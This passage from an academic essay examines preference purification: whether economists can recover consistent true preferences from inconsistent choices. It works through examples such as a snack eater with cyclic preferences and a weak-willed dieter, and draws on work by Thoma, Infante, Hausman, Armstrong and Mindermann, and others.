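The core also works well for the coffee drinker who can't taste small differences in sugar. Cups 0 and 1 taste the same to her, but she prefers cup 0 to cup 51 and is indifferent between cup 1 and cup 51, so the core ranks cup 0 above cup 1. Similar comparisons put all 401 cups in order of sweetness. It is debatable whether she really prefers one of two cups that taste the same to her, but the order follows from her own comparisons.

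A ranking can be reliable for some options and not for others. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. Suppose the snack eater prefers each of her three snacks to rice cakes with strength 6, while her cyclic preferences among the three each have strength 2. Least squares gives each snack a utility of 1.5 and rice cakes −4.5, and the cycle accounts for only 10 per cent of the total squared strength. All four methods put rice cakes last, so the friend can safely decide not to buy them. But the low overall figure doesn't help him choose among the other three, because her preferences among them are still entirely cyclic.

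Bouacida and Martin tested the two cautious methods on data from an experiment in which 102 students chose among payment plans, and on ten years of grocery purchases by 1,190 people living alone. About half of the students and all of the shoppers made choices that contained cycles. For these people, the researchers counted how many options on a menu each method still allowed as best. Unambiguous choice left an average of 1.32 options for the students and 1.33 for the shoppers, and the transitive core left 1.38 and 1.65.

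So for most people these methods leave little doubt about what to recommend, though this doesn't show that the recommendations are right. For about a fifth of the shoppers, unambiguous choice still contained cycles. Bouacida and Martin explain that both methods work less well when longer cycles are common relative to direct reversals, in which a person takes x when y is available and y when x is available. The snack eater's choices from the three pairs contain a longer cycle and no direct reversals.

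## Correcting choices with a model of the mistakes

The snack eater's friend could also ask why her choices conflict. He might assume that she has a consistent ranking, describe the errors that make her choices depart from it, and work backwards from her choices to the ranking. Infante and colleagues, borrowing a term from Hausman, call this preference purification. The ranking he infers depends heavily on how he describes the errors.

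### An unconscious patient

Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. Drugs would give her 8 more years of life for certain. An operation would give her 20 years if it worked, but she would die at once if it failed. Before she fell ill, she answered two survey questions:

- How many years for certain would be as good as a 50 per cent chance of 20 years and a 50 per cent chance of immediate death? She said 8.
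- What chance of 20 years, with immediate death otherwise, would be as good as 8 years for certain? She said 70 per cent.

Let immediate death have a utility of 0 and 20 years a utility of 1. Under expected utility theory, 8 years has a utility of 0.50 by her first answer and 0.70 by her second. If the operation has a 60 per cent chance of success, the doctor should perform it using the first figure but not using the second.

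Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, propose a correction for cases like this, where nobody can go back to the person to resolve the inconsistency. They use prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose under risk. It includes two distortions: probability weighting, which is treating a probability as higher or lower than it is, and loss aversion, the stronger reaction to losses that may explain the mug sellers' high prices.

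The doctor needs figures for both distortions. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that people treat a 50 per cent chance of a gain as if it were 42 per cent, a 70 per cent chance of a gain as 53 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance of a loss as 33 per cent. They also estimated that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains.

In the first question, the patient compares everything with immediate death, so both 8 years and 20 years are gains. Her answer then makes 8 years worth 0.42 × 1 = 0.42. In the second question, she starts with 8 certain years and thinks of the gamble as a chance to gain 12 more or lose the 8 she has. If u is the utility of 8 years, her answer means that

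0.53 × (1 − u) = 2.25 × 0.33 × u,

which also makes u about 0.42. The two answers now agree. The doctor then sets the distortions aside and applies expected utility theory with the corrected figure, so he operates if the chance of success is above 42 per cent.

In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, their correction removed the discrepancy between these two kinds of question. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) compared five ways of measuring utility and found that prospect theory fitted people's answers better than the other theories it studied. *Making Everyone's Preferences Count* (Mulligan, Baid and colleagues, 2026) found both distortions in how a nationally representative sample of Americans valued health.

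But suppose the operation has a 45 per cent chance of success. Both of the patient's answers count against it. In one she considered even a 50 per cent chance no better than 8 certain years, and in the other she wanted 70 per cent. The corrected figure still favours operating, but to act on it the doctor would have to be confident that her caution was a mistake. If she dreads gambling with years she could have counted on, and still would after thinking it over, the factor of 2.25 describes something she cares about, and the doctor ignores her values if he removes it.

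His correction could be wrong even though the corrected answers agree. Suppose instead that she treats probabilities accurately but counts losses 7/3 times as much as gains. Her first answer then makes 8 years worth 0.50. Her second answer means that 0.7 × (1 − u) = 7/3 × 0.3 × u, where u is the value of 8 years, so u is also 0.50. Both corrections make her consistent, but at a 45 per cent chance of success one favours the operation and the other favours the drugs. Further survey questions could show which set of distortions predicts her answers better, but not whether a distortion is a mistake.

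### Snacks she can justify

Misjudged odds can't explain the food cycle, because it involves no gambles. Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni (2008), in *Rationalization*, describe a different kind of interference. In their model, a person has a preference ranking and some rationales, which are other rankings she can use to justify a choice. She can justify an option if at least one rationale ranks it above everything else on the menu. She chooses the justifiable option she likes best.

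Suppose the snack eater likes filling food best, but feels she needs an excuse for a snack. Her excuse can be that the snack is light or that it is a sweet treat.

| | Best to worst |
|---|---|
| Her preference | Hot dog, chocolate, popcorn |
| Rationale: it's light | Popcorn, hot dog, chocolate |
| Rationale: it's a treat | Chocolate, popcorn, hot dog |

A hot dog is lighter than chocolate, but chocolate is sweeter, so she can justify either and takes the hot dog. She can also justify either chocolate or popcorn, and takes the chocolate. But popcorn is both lighter and sweeter than a hot dog, so she has no excuse for the hot dog and takes the popcorn. Her choices form the food cycle although her preferences are transitive.

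When all three snacks are available, she can't justify the hot dog, so she takes the chocolate. If she can justify chocolate against both of the other snacks, she can also justify it against the hot dog alone. So when she takes the hot dog over chocolate, she must like the hot dog better. The swaps index, by contrast, ranks the hot dog last based on the same four choices. Her choices don't determine where popcorn ranks in her preferences unless the observer also assumes that each rationale ranks all three snacks.

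Cherepanov and colleagues prove their theory is testable. If someone takes a over b when offered only those two, and also takes a from some larger menu, the theory predicts that she will never take b from a smaller menu that includes both and is drawn from the larger one. But no menu falls between two snacks and three, so none of the snack eater's choices from these three snacks could refute the theory.

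It is also unclear why the preference, rather than the rationales, should represent what a person values. Cherepanov and colleagues discuss a 1979 experiment on discrimination, in which some people:

- chose film 1 alone over film 2 alone
- chose film 2 alone over film 1 with a person in a wheelchair
- chose film 1 with that person over film 1 alone

Their explanation is that these people preferred to avoid the person in the wheelchair but could justify it only when the films were different. That is plausible, but some of them might have been ashamed of wanting to avoid a disabled person and thought the choice they could justify was closer to their values. The snack eater could say the same about the hot dog.

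### The same behaviour, opposite values

Someone who eats candy every afternoon may value candy and be good at getting what she values, or she may value being thin and be bad at achieving it. Her behaviour alone doesn't show which is true. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general this problem is. Armstrong and Mindermann studied whether a computer program could learn what people want by watching them, but their argument also applies to human observers.

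Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a value, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all her skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts. But for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is short, because one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the person values. Watching her for longer doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

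The dieter who declines candy a week ahead and then eats it on the day could fit any of these descriptions:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Declining candy in advance and eating it on the day | Always takes the best action |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |
| Ordering candy in advance and refusing it on the day | Always takes the worst action |
| Losing weight | Plans well, but gives in when candy is within reach |

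Most people would dismiss the middle two as absurd and find the first suspiciously convenient. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, seems to favour these three wrong descriptions over the last one, even though it is a natural way to justify rejecting them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description. Any description that fits the dieter must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. The first three need little else, because a program can copy the behaviour and add a short instruction such as "value whatever she does". The last one must also specify which of her actions are lapses and how serious each lapse is.

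We can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite either. If we reverse everything the dieter values and make her planner aim for the worst outcome instead of the best, the changes cancel out and her behaviour stays the same. The new description is hardly any longer.

These results depend on using a programming language in which such changes are short. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible description was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that sensible descriptions are more complex than absurd ones. They give informal reasons, such as that people disagree about what is rational in the Allais paradox. The point about opposite values doesn't need this conjecture.

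An obvious reply is that people judge each other's desires and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share some beliefs about what someone is likely to value and what counts as roughly rational, which can't have come from observing behaviour alone. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer the rest. The doctor makes such an assumption when he treats loss aversion as a bias. So do Apesteguia and Ballester when they assume that people choose the better of two options more often than the worse.

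Shared assumptions make it easy to rule out that a dieter always aims for the worst outcome. It is harder to tell whether she is weak-willed or has changed her mind, and observers who agree about nearly everything else may disagree on this.

### Guests who eat past the point of wanting more

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) study the problem for online platforms that infer what people want from how long they stay. They compare such a platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest hopes the host will move it away.

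In their model, a person has a considered self and an impulsive self. After each item, her considered self wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough, her impulsive self still carries on after each item with probability p. An item she wants is worth v on average to her considered self, and every item costs her W, which for a platform is the value of the time. We can apply the model to a bowl of candy by letting W stand for the effect of each piece on her weight. The number of pieces she eats is on average

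1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and her expected utility, as her considered self judges it, is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the pieces she wants and the second covers the pieces she eats after that. Let v be 3 and W be 1, and compare two guests:

| | q | p | Pieces she wants | Pieces she eats | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.75 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
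| Beth | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Ann is much happier with her evening than Beth, but the host can't tell this by counting wrappers. Swapping p and q doesn't change the probability that a guest eats any given number of pieces, so Ann's and Beth's totals would have the same distribution however many parties he gave.

Suppose he now buys candy that is harder to stop eating, which raises Beth's p to 0.8. She eats 6 pieces on average, and her utility falls to 0. If p rose further, she would stay at home. A well-meaning host who served whatever his guests ate most of could therefore see consumption rise until they suddenly stopped coming. Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that appealing to impulse is always bad, since people may also be glad to have eaten food that is hard to stop eating.

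They treat the considered self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. That is reasonable for someone who eats chips without noticing. But when a guest planned to have two pieces and then happily changed her mind, the host most needs to know which preference is her actual one, and this choice assumes the answer.

### What other evidence could add

The host could ask his guests how many pieces they had wanted. Beth would say two, and he could infer from the gap between two and five that her p was high. This assumes that she remembers accurately, answers honestly and speaks for her considered self. Kleinberg and colleagues add that he shouldn't simply try to minimise the gap, because a guest who stays at home has no gap. Answering a question is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies to it too. Statements become useful with only the mild assumption that people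 usually mean what they say. But what people say they value can depend on something as trivial as the order of the questions.

An observer might time how quickly a dieter reaches for a bowl of candy. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues take a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model the impulsive self reacts faster. If the dieter grabs the candy in half a second, one observer will conclude that she clearly prefers it, and another that she hasn't yet considered it. Her speed may show how strongly the candy attracts her, but an observer can infer what she values from it only by assuming that the attraction reflects her judgement.

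Another test is to interrupt the guests. If the host took the candy away for five minutes, a guest who still wanted it would probably go and find it, while one eating on impulse would probably stop. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms could learn about users in the same way by inserting breaks. The test works only if a pause gives the considered self control, which they acknowledge behavioural data alone can't establish.

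Armstrong and Mindermann consider looking at how a person reaches her decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably winning. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two aims are exact opposites here, but her call fits both. An observer who could follow her reasoning step by step could tell them apart, but only if he already knew what each step was about, and working that out for a human brain is itself a difficult problem.

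He could also look at what people choose when they are paying full attention. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, as quoted by Infante and colleagues, count decisions as bad if people would not have made them with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Attention alone may be enough for the households that overpay for energy. If a household switches once it sees the total yearly cost of each tariff, its earlier choice was almost certainly a mistake, because tariffs can be ranked by price without relying on anyone's judgement. Candy and weight loss can't be ranked that way. Full attention helps with that choice only if it doesn't change how important each consideration seems, and people tend to overrate whatever they are thinking about, whether that is the candy or the diet.

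## Whether there are true preferences to uncover

Thaler and Sunstein assume that a person with perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control would rank her options consistently. Other forms of preference purification make similar assumptions. If these assumptions are wrong, the snack eater's friend could know everything about her and still not find her true ranking, because none would exist.

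### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification relies on a picture of the mind that psychology doesn't support. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Purification treats some of a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes.
2. A choice counts as a mistake only by comparison with the preferences she would have acted on if her reasoning hadn't gone wrong.
3. Those preferences must be consistent and must not vary with irrelevant features of the setting, or they couldn't serve as a standard.
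4. They must also be her own, because the economists who purify preferences want to make people better off by their own judgement.
5. So purification assumes that she has a capacity to reason her way to a consistent ranking, and that psychological distortions hide it.
6. Psychology gives no evidence that people have this capacity.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call the supposed capacity the inner rational agent. In *‘On the Econ within’*, they make clear that they mean economists proceed as if each person had a second person inside, not that anyone believes this.

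Economists might identify the inner rational agent with what psychologists call slow, deliberate thinking, and blame fast, automatic thinking for the distortions. Infante and colleagues answer that automatic thinking evolved earlier, so it should be able to produce fairly successful behaviour without help. Deliberate thinking seems to start when automatic thinking runs into difficulty, which gives us no reason to expect that deliberate thinking could rank every option consistently by itself.

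They also question whether the errors that purification removes are really errors. The doctor who corrected his unconscious patient's survey answers assumed that people misjudge probabilities. If he applied the same method to the Allais paradox, he would treat people as if they had false beliefs about their chances. But the experimenter has just told them that the chance of winning nothing is 1 per cent, and they would say so if asked.

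Another of their criticisms is less convincing. Psychologists can explain why people choose prominently displayed food by describing what draws their attention, and Infante and colleagues say that calling one pattern of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation. But we can also explain, without mentioning the right answer, why a child writes that 7 × 8 is 54, and the child has still made a mistake. Arithmetic provides a standard that doesn't depend on what the child thinks, but it is harder to say what could provide one for a choice between cake and fruit.

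### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

Infante and colleagues explore this difficulty with an example adapted from Thaler and Sunstein. Joe eats in a cafeteria that offers cream cake and fruit. He takes whichever is displayed more prominently, and would pay slightly more for it. The director has to put one at the front, and wants the display that best satisfies Joe's true preferences.

She imagines SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows everything ever published about cake and fruit. If his choice didn't depend on the display, she could learn from it what Joe really prefers.

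SuperReasoner agrees that an item's place on the counter doesn't affect how good it is. If he concluded that the fruit was better, he would have no trouble resisting the cake. But to conclude that, he has to weigh the pleasure of the cake against the health benefits of the fruit, and he can't work out from logic or information how much weight to give each. Suppose he can't conclude that either is better or that they are equally good, and he still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, as Joe does. Infante and colleagues think he would violate no principle of sound reasoning by taking it. If so, someone can choose differently in different settings without making a mistake.

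Infante and colleagues doubt that rationality requires complete preferences. They note that a person who never trades anything is safe from money pumps, even if no ranking could explain her choices. If rationality did require complete preferences, as an economist might argue, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking of the cake and the fruit. The director couldn't discover it by studying Joe, and there would be little reason to call it Joe's.

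The example shows that perfect reasoning might fail to settle a choice, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Infante and colleagues stipulate that nothing in SuperReasoner's reasoning settles the choice. Someone who thinks Joe plainly cares more about his health will reject that stipulation.

### Hausman's defence

Hausman's reply is roughly of this kind. He agrees that there are no inner rational agents but denies that purification needs them. Suppose someone generally cares about her health and appearance, and deeply regrets her occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts are enough to show that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational. On this view, a friend could work out her true preference from her goals and regrets, without supposing that a hidden part of her had already weighed everything up.

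Infante and colleagues respond by adding detail about Joe. He cares about his health and appearance, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. In the cafeteria, hungry and looking at the cake, he judges that this is a time to be spontaneous. Later, he sees his waistline in a mirror and regrets eating the cake. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have stood in the cafeteria regretting that he had to eat fruit. His regrets depend on where he is, just as his choices do. Asking him which setting brings out his true self might not help, because his answer could also depend on where he was when asked.

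Hausman also suggests that experimenters could find out what people prefer by presenting the options without bias. Infante and colleagues point to preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. Neither choosing nor pricing is obviously biased, so it is unclear which one an unbiased experiment would use.

These replies work only when Joe's judgement changes with the setting. If he thinks, even with the cake in his hand, that he ought to have taken the fruit, then he judges the same way in the cafeteria as at the mirror, and an observer can say that he prefers fruit without appealing to an inner rational agent. So Hausman is right about the weak-willed dieter, but his defence doesn't extend to the dieter who sincerely changes her mind when the tray arrives.

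### Consistency without an inner agent

Lukas Beck defends purification by redefining purified preferences as those a person would have if she met the requirements of structural rationality but her attitudes otherwise stayed as close as possible to what they are now. Structural rationality concerns how someone's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however she came to have them. For example, it requires her to have transitive preferences and to intend whatever she believes is both necessary for her goals and up to her. Beck's definition doesn't depend on a hidden capacity, so the lack of psychological evidence for one doesn't count against it.

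Beck's view runs into difficulty when several equally small changes would each make a person consistent. Suppose the dieter intends to lose weight and believes that this means refusing the candy, but intends to eat the candy anyway. She could become consistent either by deciding not to eat the candy or by giving up trying to lose weight. Beck accepts that such ties can occur and proposes to break them with general knowledge about what is good for people, such as that health usually makes a life go better. He can do this because he treats purified preferences as evidence of what is good for someone, which other evidence can supplement. If a person consistently preferred a diet full of cake, Beck would give her preference more weight than the general truth about health.

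The food cycle produces the same kind of tie, since reversing any one of the snack eater's three preferences is an equally small change. If the friend uses general knowledge about health to break the tie, he will probably put popcorn first because it has the fewest calories. That may be good advice, but he can justify it only by pointing to what is good for most people. Her own attitudes didn't favour putting popcorn first, so the ranking is not a faithful account of them.

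### Preferences that vary with the setting

Another response is to drop the assumption that true preferences must be the same in every setting. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *The view from Manywhere*, describe someone who often has lunch with colleagues at a restaurant with delicious but oversized desserts. A dessert will give her pleasure now and make her sleepy in the afternoon. Whether she orders one depends on her mood, what her colleagues have ordered, and whether the chef has put a dessert near her table.

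They distinguish the features of an option that influence a person's choice from those she knows about and those she thinks matter. In their example, a customer notices that a cake is on a blue plate, but not that it stands in front of the other desserts or that it is sugar-free. The cake's position influences his choice, although he would call it irrelevant. The lack of sugar doesn't influence it because he doesn't know about it, but he would care if he did.

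An observer could try to work out what the customer would choose if only the features that matter to him influenced his choice. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev deny that this choice would be more authentically his than the ones he makes in real settings. They think he should compare his different judgements himself, and that he can do this better when he knows more about the settings that might sway him. Their approach helps the customer think about his choice, but it doesn't give an observer a ranking to attribute to him.

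Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, argues that economists can still use true preferences as a standard if they find out why a person's choices vary with the setting, because the reason determines whether they may correct those choices. If Joe takes the cake because he didn't see the fruit at the back, he has missed something he cares about. If he saw both, had no settled preference between them, and took the cake because of how they were displayed, there is nothing to correct.

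Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also thinks the case against inner rational agents does not rule out preference-based theories of welfare. On the theories he defends, a person is better off when she gets what she prefers on the basis of accurate information and careful judgement, and her preferences can count even if they are partly inconsistent. If that is right, the snack eater can be better off getting a hot dog when she prefers it to rice cakes, even while her preferences among her three favourites form a circle.

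### The precision fallacy

Thoma agrees that the inner rational agent is implausible. If the snack eater had one, at least one of her three choices would go against her own better judgement, but she may sincerely affirm all three. Thoma's own argument doesn't depend on this, because it applies even if purified preferences are only the preferences a person ought to have, as they are for Beck.

Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that expected utility theory is the correct theory of rationality, and that an observer could get all the evidence he wanted. Her argument can be set out in four steps:

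1. Rationality requires a person to have complete and transitive preferences that don't shift with time or setting for no good reason.
2. What is good for her by her own standards depends on what her desires and commitments, taken together, support.
3. They may support several complete and transitive rankings equally well.
4. If they do, then until she settles on one, no single ranking measures what is good for her.

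The precision fallacy is to infer from the first step alone that a precise ranking would measure her welfare correctly. A person who ought to adopt some consistent ranking may not have to adopt any particular one, just as a diner who must order a main course doesn't have to order the fish.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, and Thoma gives several reasons to accept it. One is that desires can be vague. A series of flats could run from clearly tacky to clearly tasteful, with each flat differing from the next only in a fixture as small as one ornate golden door handle. Someone who only wants her flat to be tasteful will be indifferent between neighbouring flats, because one door handle never turns a tacky flat into a tasteful one. But she prefers the last flat to the first, so her preferences aren't transitive. To make them transitive, she has to prefer one flat to its neighbour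 somewhere in the series, and her desire for a tasteful flat doesn't determine where.

The dieter may have a vague desire too. Suppose she wants to eat lightly today and has a bowl of forty small sweets. One more sweet never turns a light day into a heavy one, and each tastes good, so at every point she prefers to have another. Yet she would rather eat none than all forty. Consistency requires her to stop somewhere, but stopping after five sweets might fit her wish to eat lightly just as well as stopping after eight.

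Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. If they are right, there may be an exact number of sweets at which a light day ends, and so a fact about when she should stop. That would hardly help purification, since no observer could find out the number.

A person's desires can also be precise while their relative importance is unsettled. The snack eater may know exactly how much she likes filling, light and sweet food, and know only that the three matter about equally to her. Suppose she scores each snack from 1 to 3 in each respect, as before, multiplies each score by the importance of that respect, and adds up the results. With equal weights, all three snacks get 6. A small increase in one weight produces a ranking:

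| Weights for filling, light, sweet | Hot dog | Chocolate | Popcorn | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1, 1 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.2 | Hot dog, chocolate, popcorn |
| 1, 1.2, 1 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.6 | Popcorn, hot dog, chocolate |
| 1, 1, 1.2 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 6.4 | Chocolate, popcorn, hot dog |

These are the three rankings that reverse only one of her preferences. If "about equally" covers all these weights, her desires are consistent with all three rankings and don't favour any of them.

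If she were indifferent among the snacks, as the friend might suggest, any small improvement to one of them would make it her favourite. But suppose a new recipe raises the chocolate's score for sweetness from 3 to 3.1. With the weights in the top row, chocolate now gets 6.5, still less than the hot dog's 6.6. With the weights in the bottom row, it was already ahead. So her desires still don't determine which she should prefer. Thoma makes the same point about flats. If someone were indifferent between two flats, she would have to prefer a slightly larger version of either one to the other. But in practice, there may be a range of sizes for which her desires don't determine which flat she should prefer.

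The trade-off between candy and weight can be unsettled in the same way. In the earlier example, a candy bar gave the dieter 5 units of pleasure and did her 7 units of harm. Let w be how much a unit of harm to her weight matters compared with a unit of pleasure, so that the bar is worth 5 − 7w. If she has settled only that w is between 0.5 and 1, the bar could be worth anything from −2 to 1.5, and her values don't determine whether she should eat it. But they determine some other choices. A dessert with the same pleasure and 12 units of harm is worth between −7 and −1, so she should refuse it. A small sweet with the same pleasure and 2 units of harm is worth between 3 and 4, so she should eat it.

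When a person's desires don't settle a choice, an economist who insists on a precise answer has to supply it, and Thoma suspects that economists often do so using their own values. Writers on nudging, which means steering people by changing how options are presented, tend to assume that shoppers who pick up sugary snacks at the checkout really prefer something healthier, though some of those shoppers' desires may fit both options equally well. Thoma makes a similar complaint about the doctor's method, which she thinks pushes people towards neutrality about risk. Someone who makes Allais's choices could become consistent by taking fewer risks or by taking more, and Thoma hypothesises that often no psychological fact determines which would better reflect that person's attitude to risk.

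### How far the argument reaches

Thoma's paper appeared in March 2026, but earlier work contains possible answers to it. One is Beck's tiebreaker, which chooses among the rankings that a person's own attitudes permit by using facts about what is generally good for people. Thoma objects to describing the result as what the person herself wants, though she doesn't deny that there can be good reasons to choose this way.

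A critic could also reject the first step. If rationality didn't require precise preferences, people would be under no pressure to settle on a ranking. As Thoma explains elsewhere, Andreou's solution to the self-torturer's problem evaluates whole series of choices by the category of outcome they lead to. This is controversial because many decision theorists think rationality's requirements apply only to a person at a single time. But if Andreou is right, economists have even less reason to attribute a precise ranking to the snack eater.

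A more serious limitation is that Thoma shows only that desires can be vague or unsettled, and does not estimate how often this explains an inconsistency. She says purification is futile in principle for people with such desires, but her argument is no objection to it for anyone else.

Households that overpay for identical electricity are a clear example. No matter how a household weighs money against comfort or the environment, the cheaper tariff is better. If a household prefers one supplier for its customer service, the two offers are not identical. Thoma's argument gives no reason to deny that overpaying is a mistake, because only one ranking of the tariffs fits the household's desires.

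### What a faithful reconstruction needs

A reconstruction of someone's preferences is faithful only if her own desires and judgements support every ranking in it. An observer who overrules one of her choices therefore needs a reason she would accept, other than that it makes her consistent. He should also rank one option above another only if it comes out ahead under every way of settling her desires that those desires permit. Otherwise, he has to leave the options unranked.

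Slips easily meet these requirements. If the snack eater reaches for the hot dog and picks up the popcorn by accident, she will say that she meant to take the hot dog. The friend can ignore that choice without adding anything to her preferences.

He can also correct for misinformation when the facts bear on something she already cares about. Suppose the snack eater compares snacks by counting advantages, and the popcorn turns out to be soaked in butter and to have more calories than the other two. She now prefers the hot dog to the popcorn because it has fewer calories and is more filling. Chocolate beats the popcorn in all three respects, and the hot dog still beats chocolate in two. Applying her own way of comparing snacks to the facts therefore removes the cycle and ranks the hot dog first, chocolate second and popcorn third.

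Someone may have settled a conflict and still act inconsistently. The weak-willed dieter agrees that no candy should rank first even while she is eating candy, so that ranking represents her accurately. To check that she has settled the matter, an observer could ask for her judgement both when she is hungry and when she isn't. It is reasonable to rely on her answer if it stays the same while her behaviour changes. If her answer changes too, she may have formed a new view, or she may never have had a settled one.

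When a person hasn't settled the conflict between their desires, no complete ranking is faithful to those desires. This is true of the snack eater whose desires permit all three rankings in the table, and of the dieter whose w could be anything from 0.5 to 1. The friend can still report what their desires do determine, for example that the dieter should refuse the dessert with 12 units of harm. Thoma thinks economists can either adopt a framework that allows gaps in the ranking, such as Bernheim and Rangel's, or keep a precise ranking and openly base part of it on something other than what the person wants. She thinks this choice is partly moral and political. Only the first approach keeps to the person's own desires. Even so, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion works from choices, so it can rank two options just because a person with unsettled desires happened to choose the same way every time.

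An observer may still have practical reasons to fill the gaps. Infante and colleagues compare this to an economist whose model of unemployment needs one address for every job seeker. Some people have two homes and some have none, so he assigns addresses somewhat arbitrarily, without claiming to have discovered where they really live. Similarly, a doctor could construct a consistent ranking for an unconscious patient because he needs one to reach a decision. Infante and colleagues call this regularisation, and they don't object to it as long as nobody presents the result as the patient's true preferences.

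The snack eater can also settle the matter herself by deciding, on reflection, that she cares most about being full. Her desires are then more precise, and the ranking that puts the hot dog first reflects them. If she instead adopts that ranking only because she is tired of losing money to the vendor, her choices will be consistent but her desires will be as unsettled as before, and Thoma thinks it may still be indeterminate which snack is best for her.

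Thoma argues that economists face an especially hard case when a person's desires are precise but support only inconsistent preferences. A princess who prefers whichever of any two princes would win a boxing match knows exactly what she wants, has all the facts and has made no mistake. An economist could call her desire irrational, but that would be correcting what she wants rather than helping her get it. To describe her preferences faithfully, the economist has to include the cycle.

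## What a better-informed self would want

The snack eater's cycle disappeared when she learned how much butter was on the popcorn, even though nobody had asked her to be consistent. Her idealised preferences are what she would want, or want for her actual self, if she were better informed and reasoned better. Many philosophers think these preferences are a better guide to her good than her current ones, and some think they define her good. Preference purification aims to make her ranking consistent, whereas idealisation changes her knowledge and reasoning, which may or may not make her ranking consistent.

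Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives examples of why it is attractive to defer to better-informed preferences. A thirsty man no longer wants to drink from a glass once he learns that it holds poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged loses the wish on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. In both cases the later desire seems better than the earlier one, and the information seems to be the reason.

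*Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick, who considered the view that a person's good is what she would desire if she could foresee perfectly, both emotionally and intellectually, what getting it would be like. Later versions differ over what to change about the person, and over whether her good is what her improved self would want for herself or for the person she actually is.

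### Desires that survive the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person confronts a desire with the relevant facts by picturing them repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. The desire is rational if it would survive this process, and irrational otherwise.

The dieter could picture what a candy bar a day will do to her weight each time the tray arrives. If doing this enough times would end her craving, the craving is irrational in Brandt's sense. Repetition matters because she may already know the facts without being moved by them. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 she will dread dying of lung cancer, but finds 60 too far away to worry about. If facts and logic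 could remove her desire to start smoking, losing it would serve desires she will have later, although they hardly move her now.

Brandt adds that a desire is irrational only to the extent that this treatment would actually diminish it. If two dieters pictured the same facts and only one lost her craving, only her craving would be irrational. Whether a desire is irrational then seems to depend on how easily the facts condition a person, as well as on what the facts are. The chapter objects instead that Brandt wanted his definition to stay in touch with reality, but what therapy "would actually" do to someone who never has it is still hypothetical.

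The snack eater wants her food to be filling, light and sweet. None of these desires rests on a mistake, so all three would presumably survive Brandt's test. But the test includes no rule for combining them, so her cyclic preferences could survive too.

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which she shows in her behaviour, from her true preferences. The latter are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. He still held, in a passage Heathwood quotes, that the ultimate criterion of what is good for someone can only be her own wants and preferences.

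The dieter's true preference depends on which state of mind is better for rational choice. If a craving hinders rational choice, her true preference is the one she had when she planned her diet. But planning a diet may lead her to exaggerate the importance of her weight, so an observer who picks the calmer state of mind is already favouring the preference she had when planning. The snack eater's true preferences depend on what careful reasoning requires. If it includes making her preferences transitive, her true preferences can't form a cycle, but Harsanyi's definition doesn't determine which of her three original preferences she would give up.

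### Lonnie and the glass of milk

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination, and faultless reasoning about means to ends. He calls this improved person A+. He then asks what A+ would want her ordinary self to want, or to seek, if she were about to find herself in A's actual condition and circumstances.

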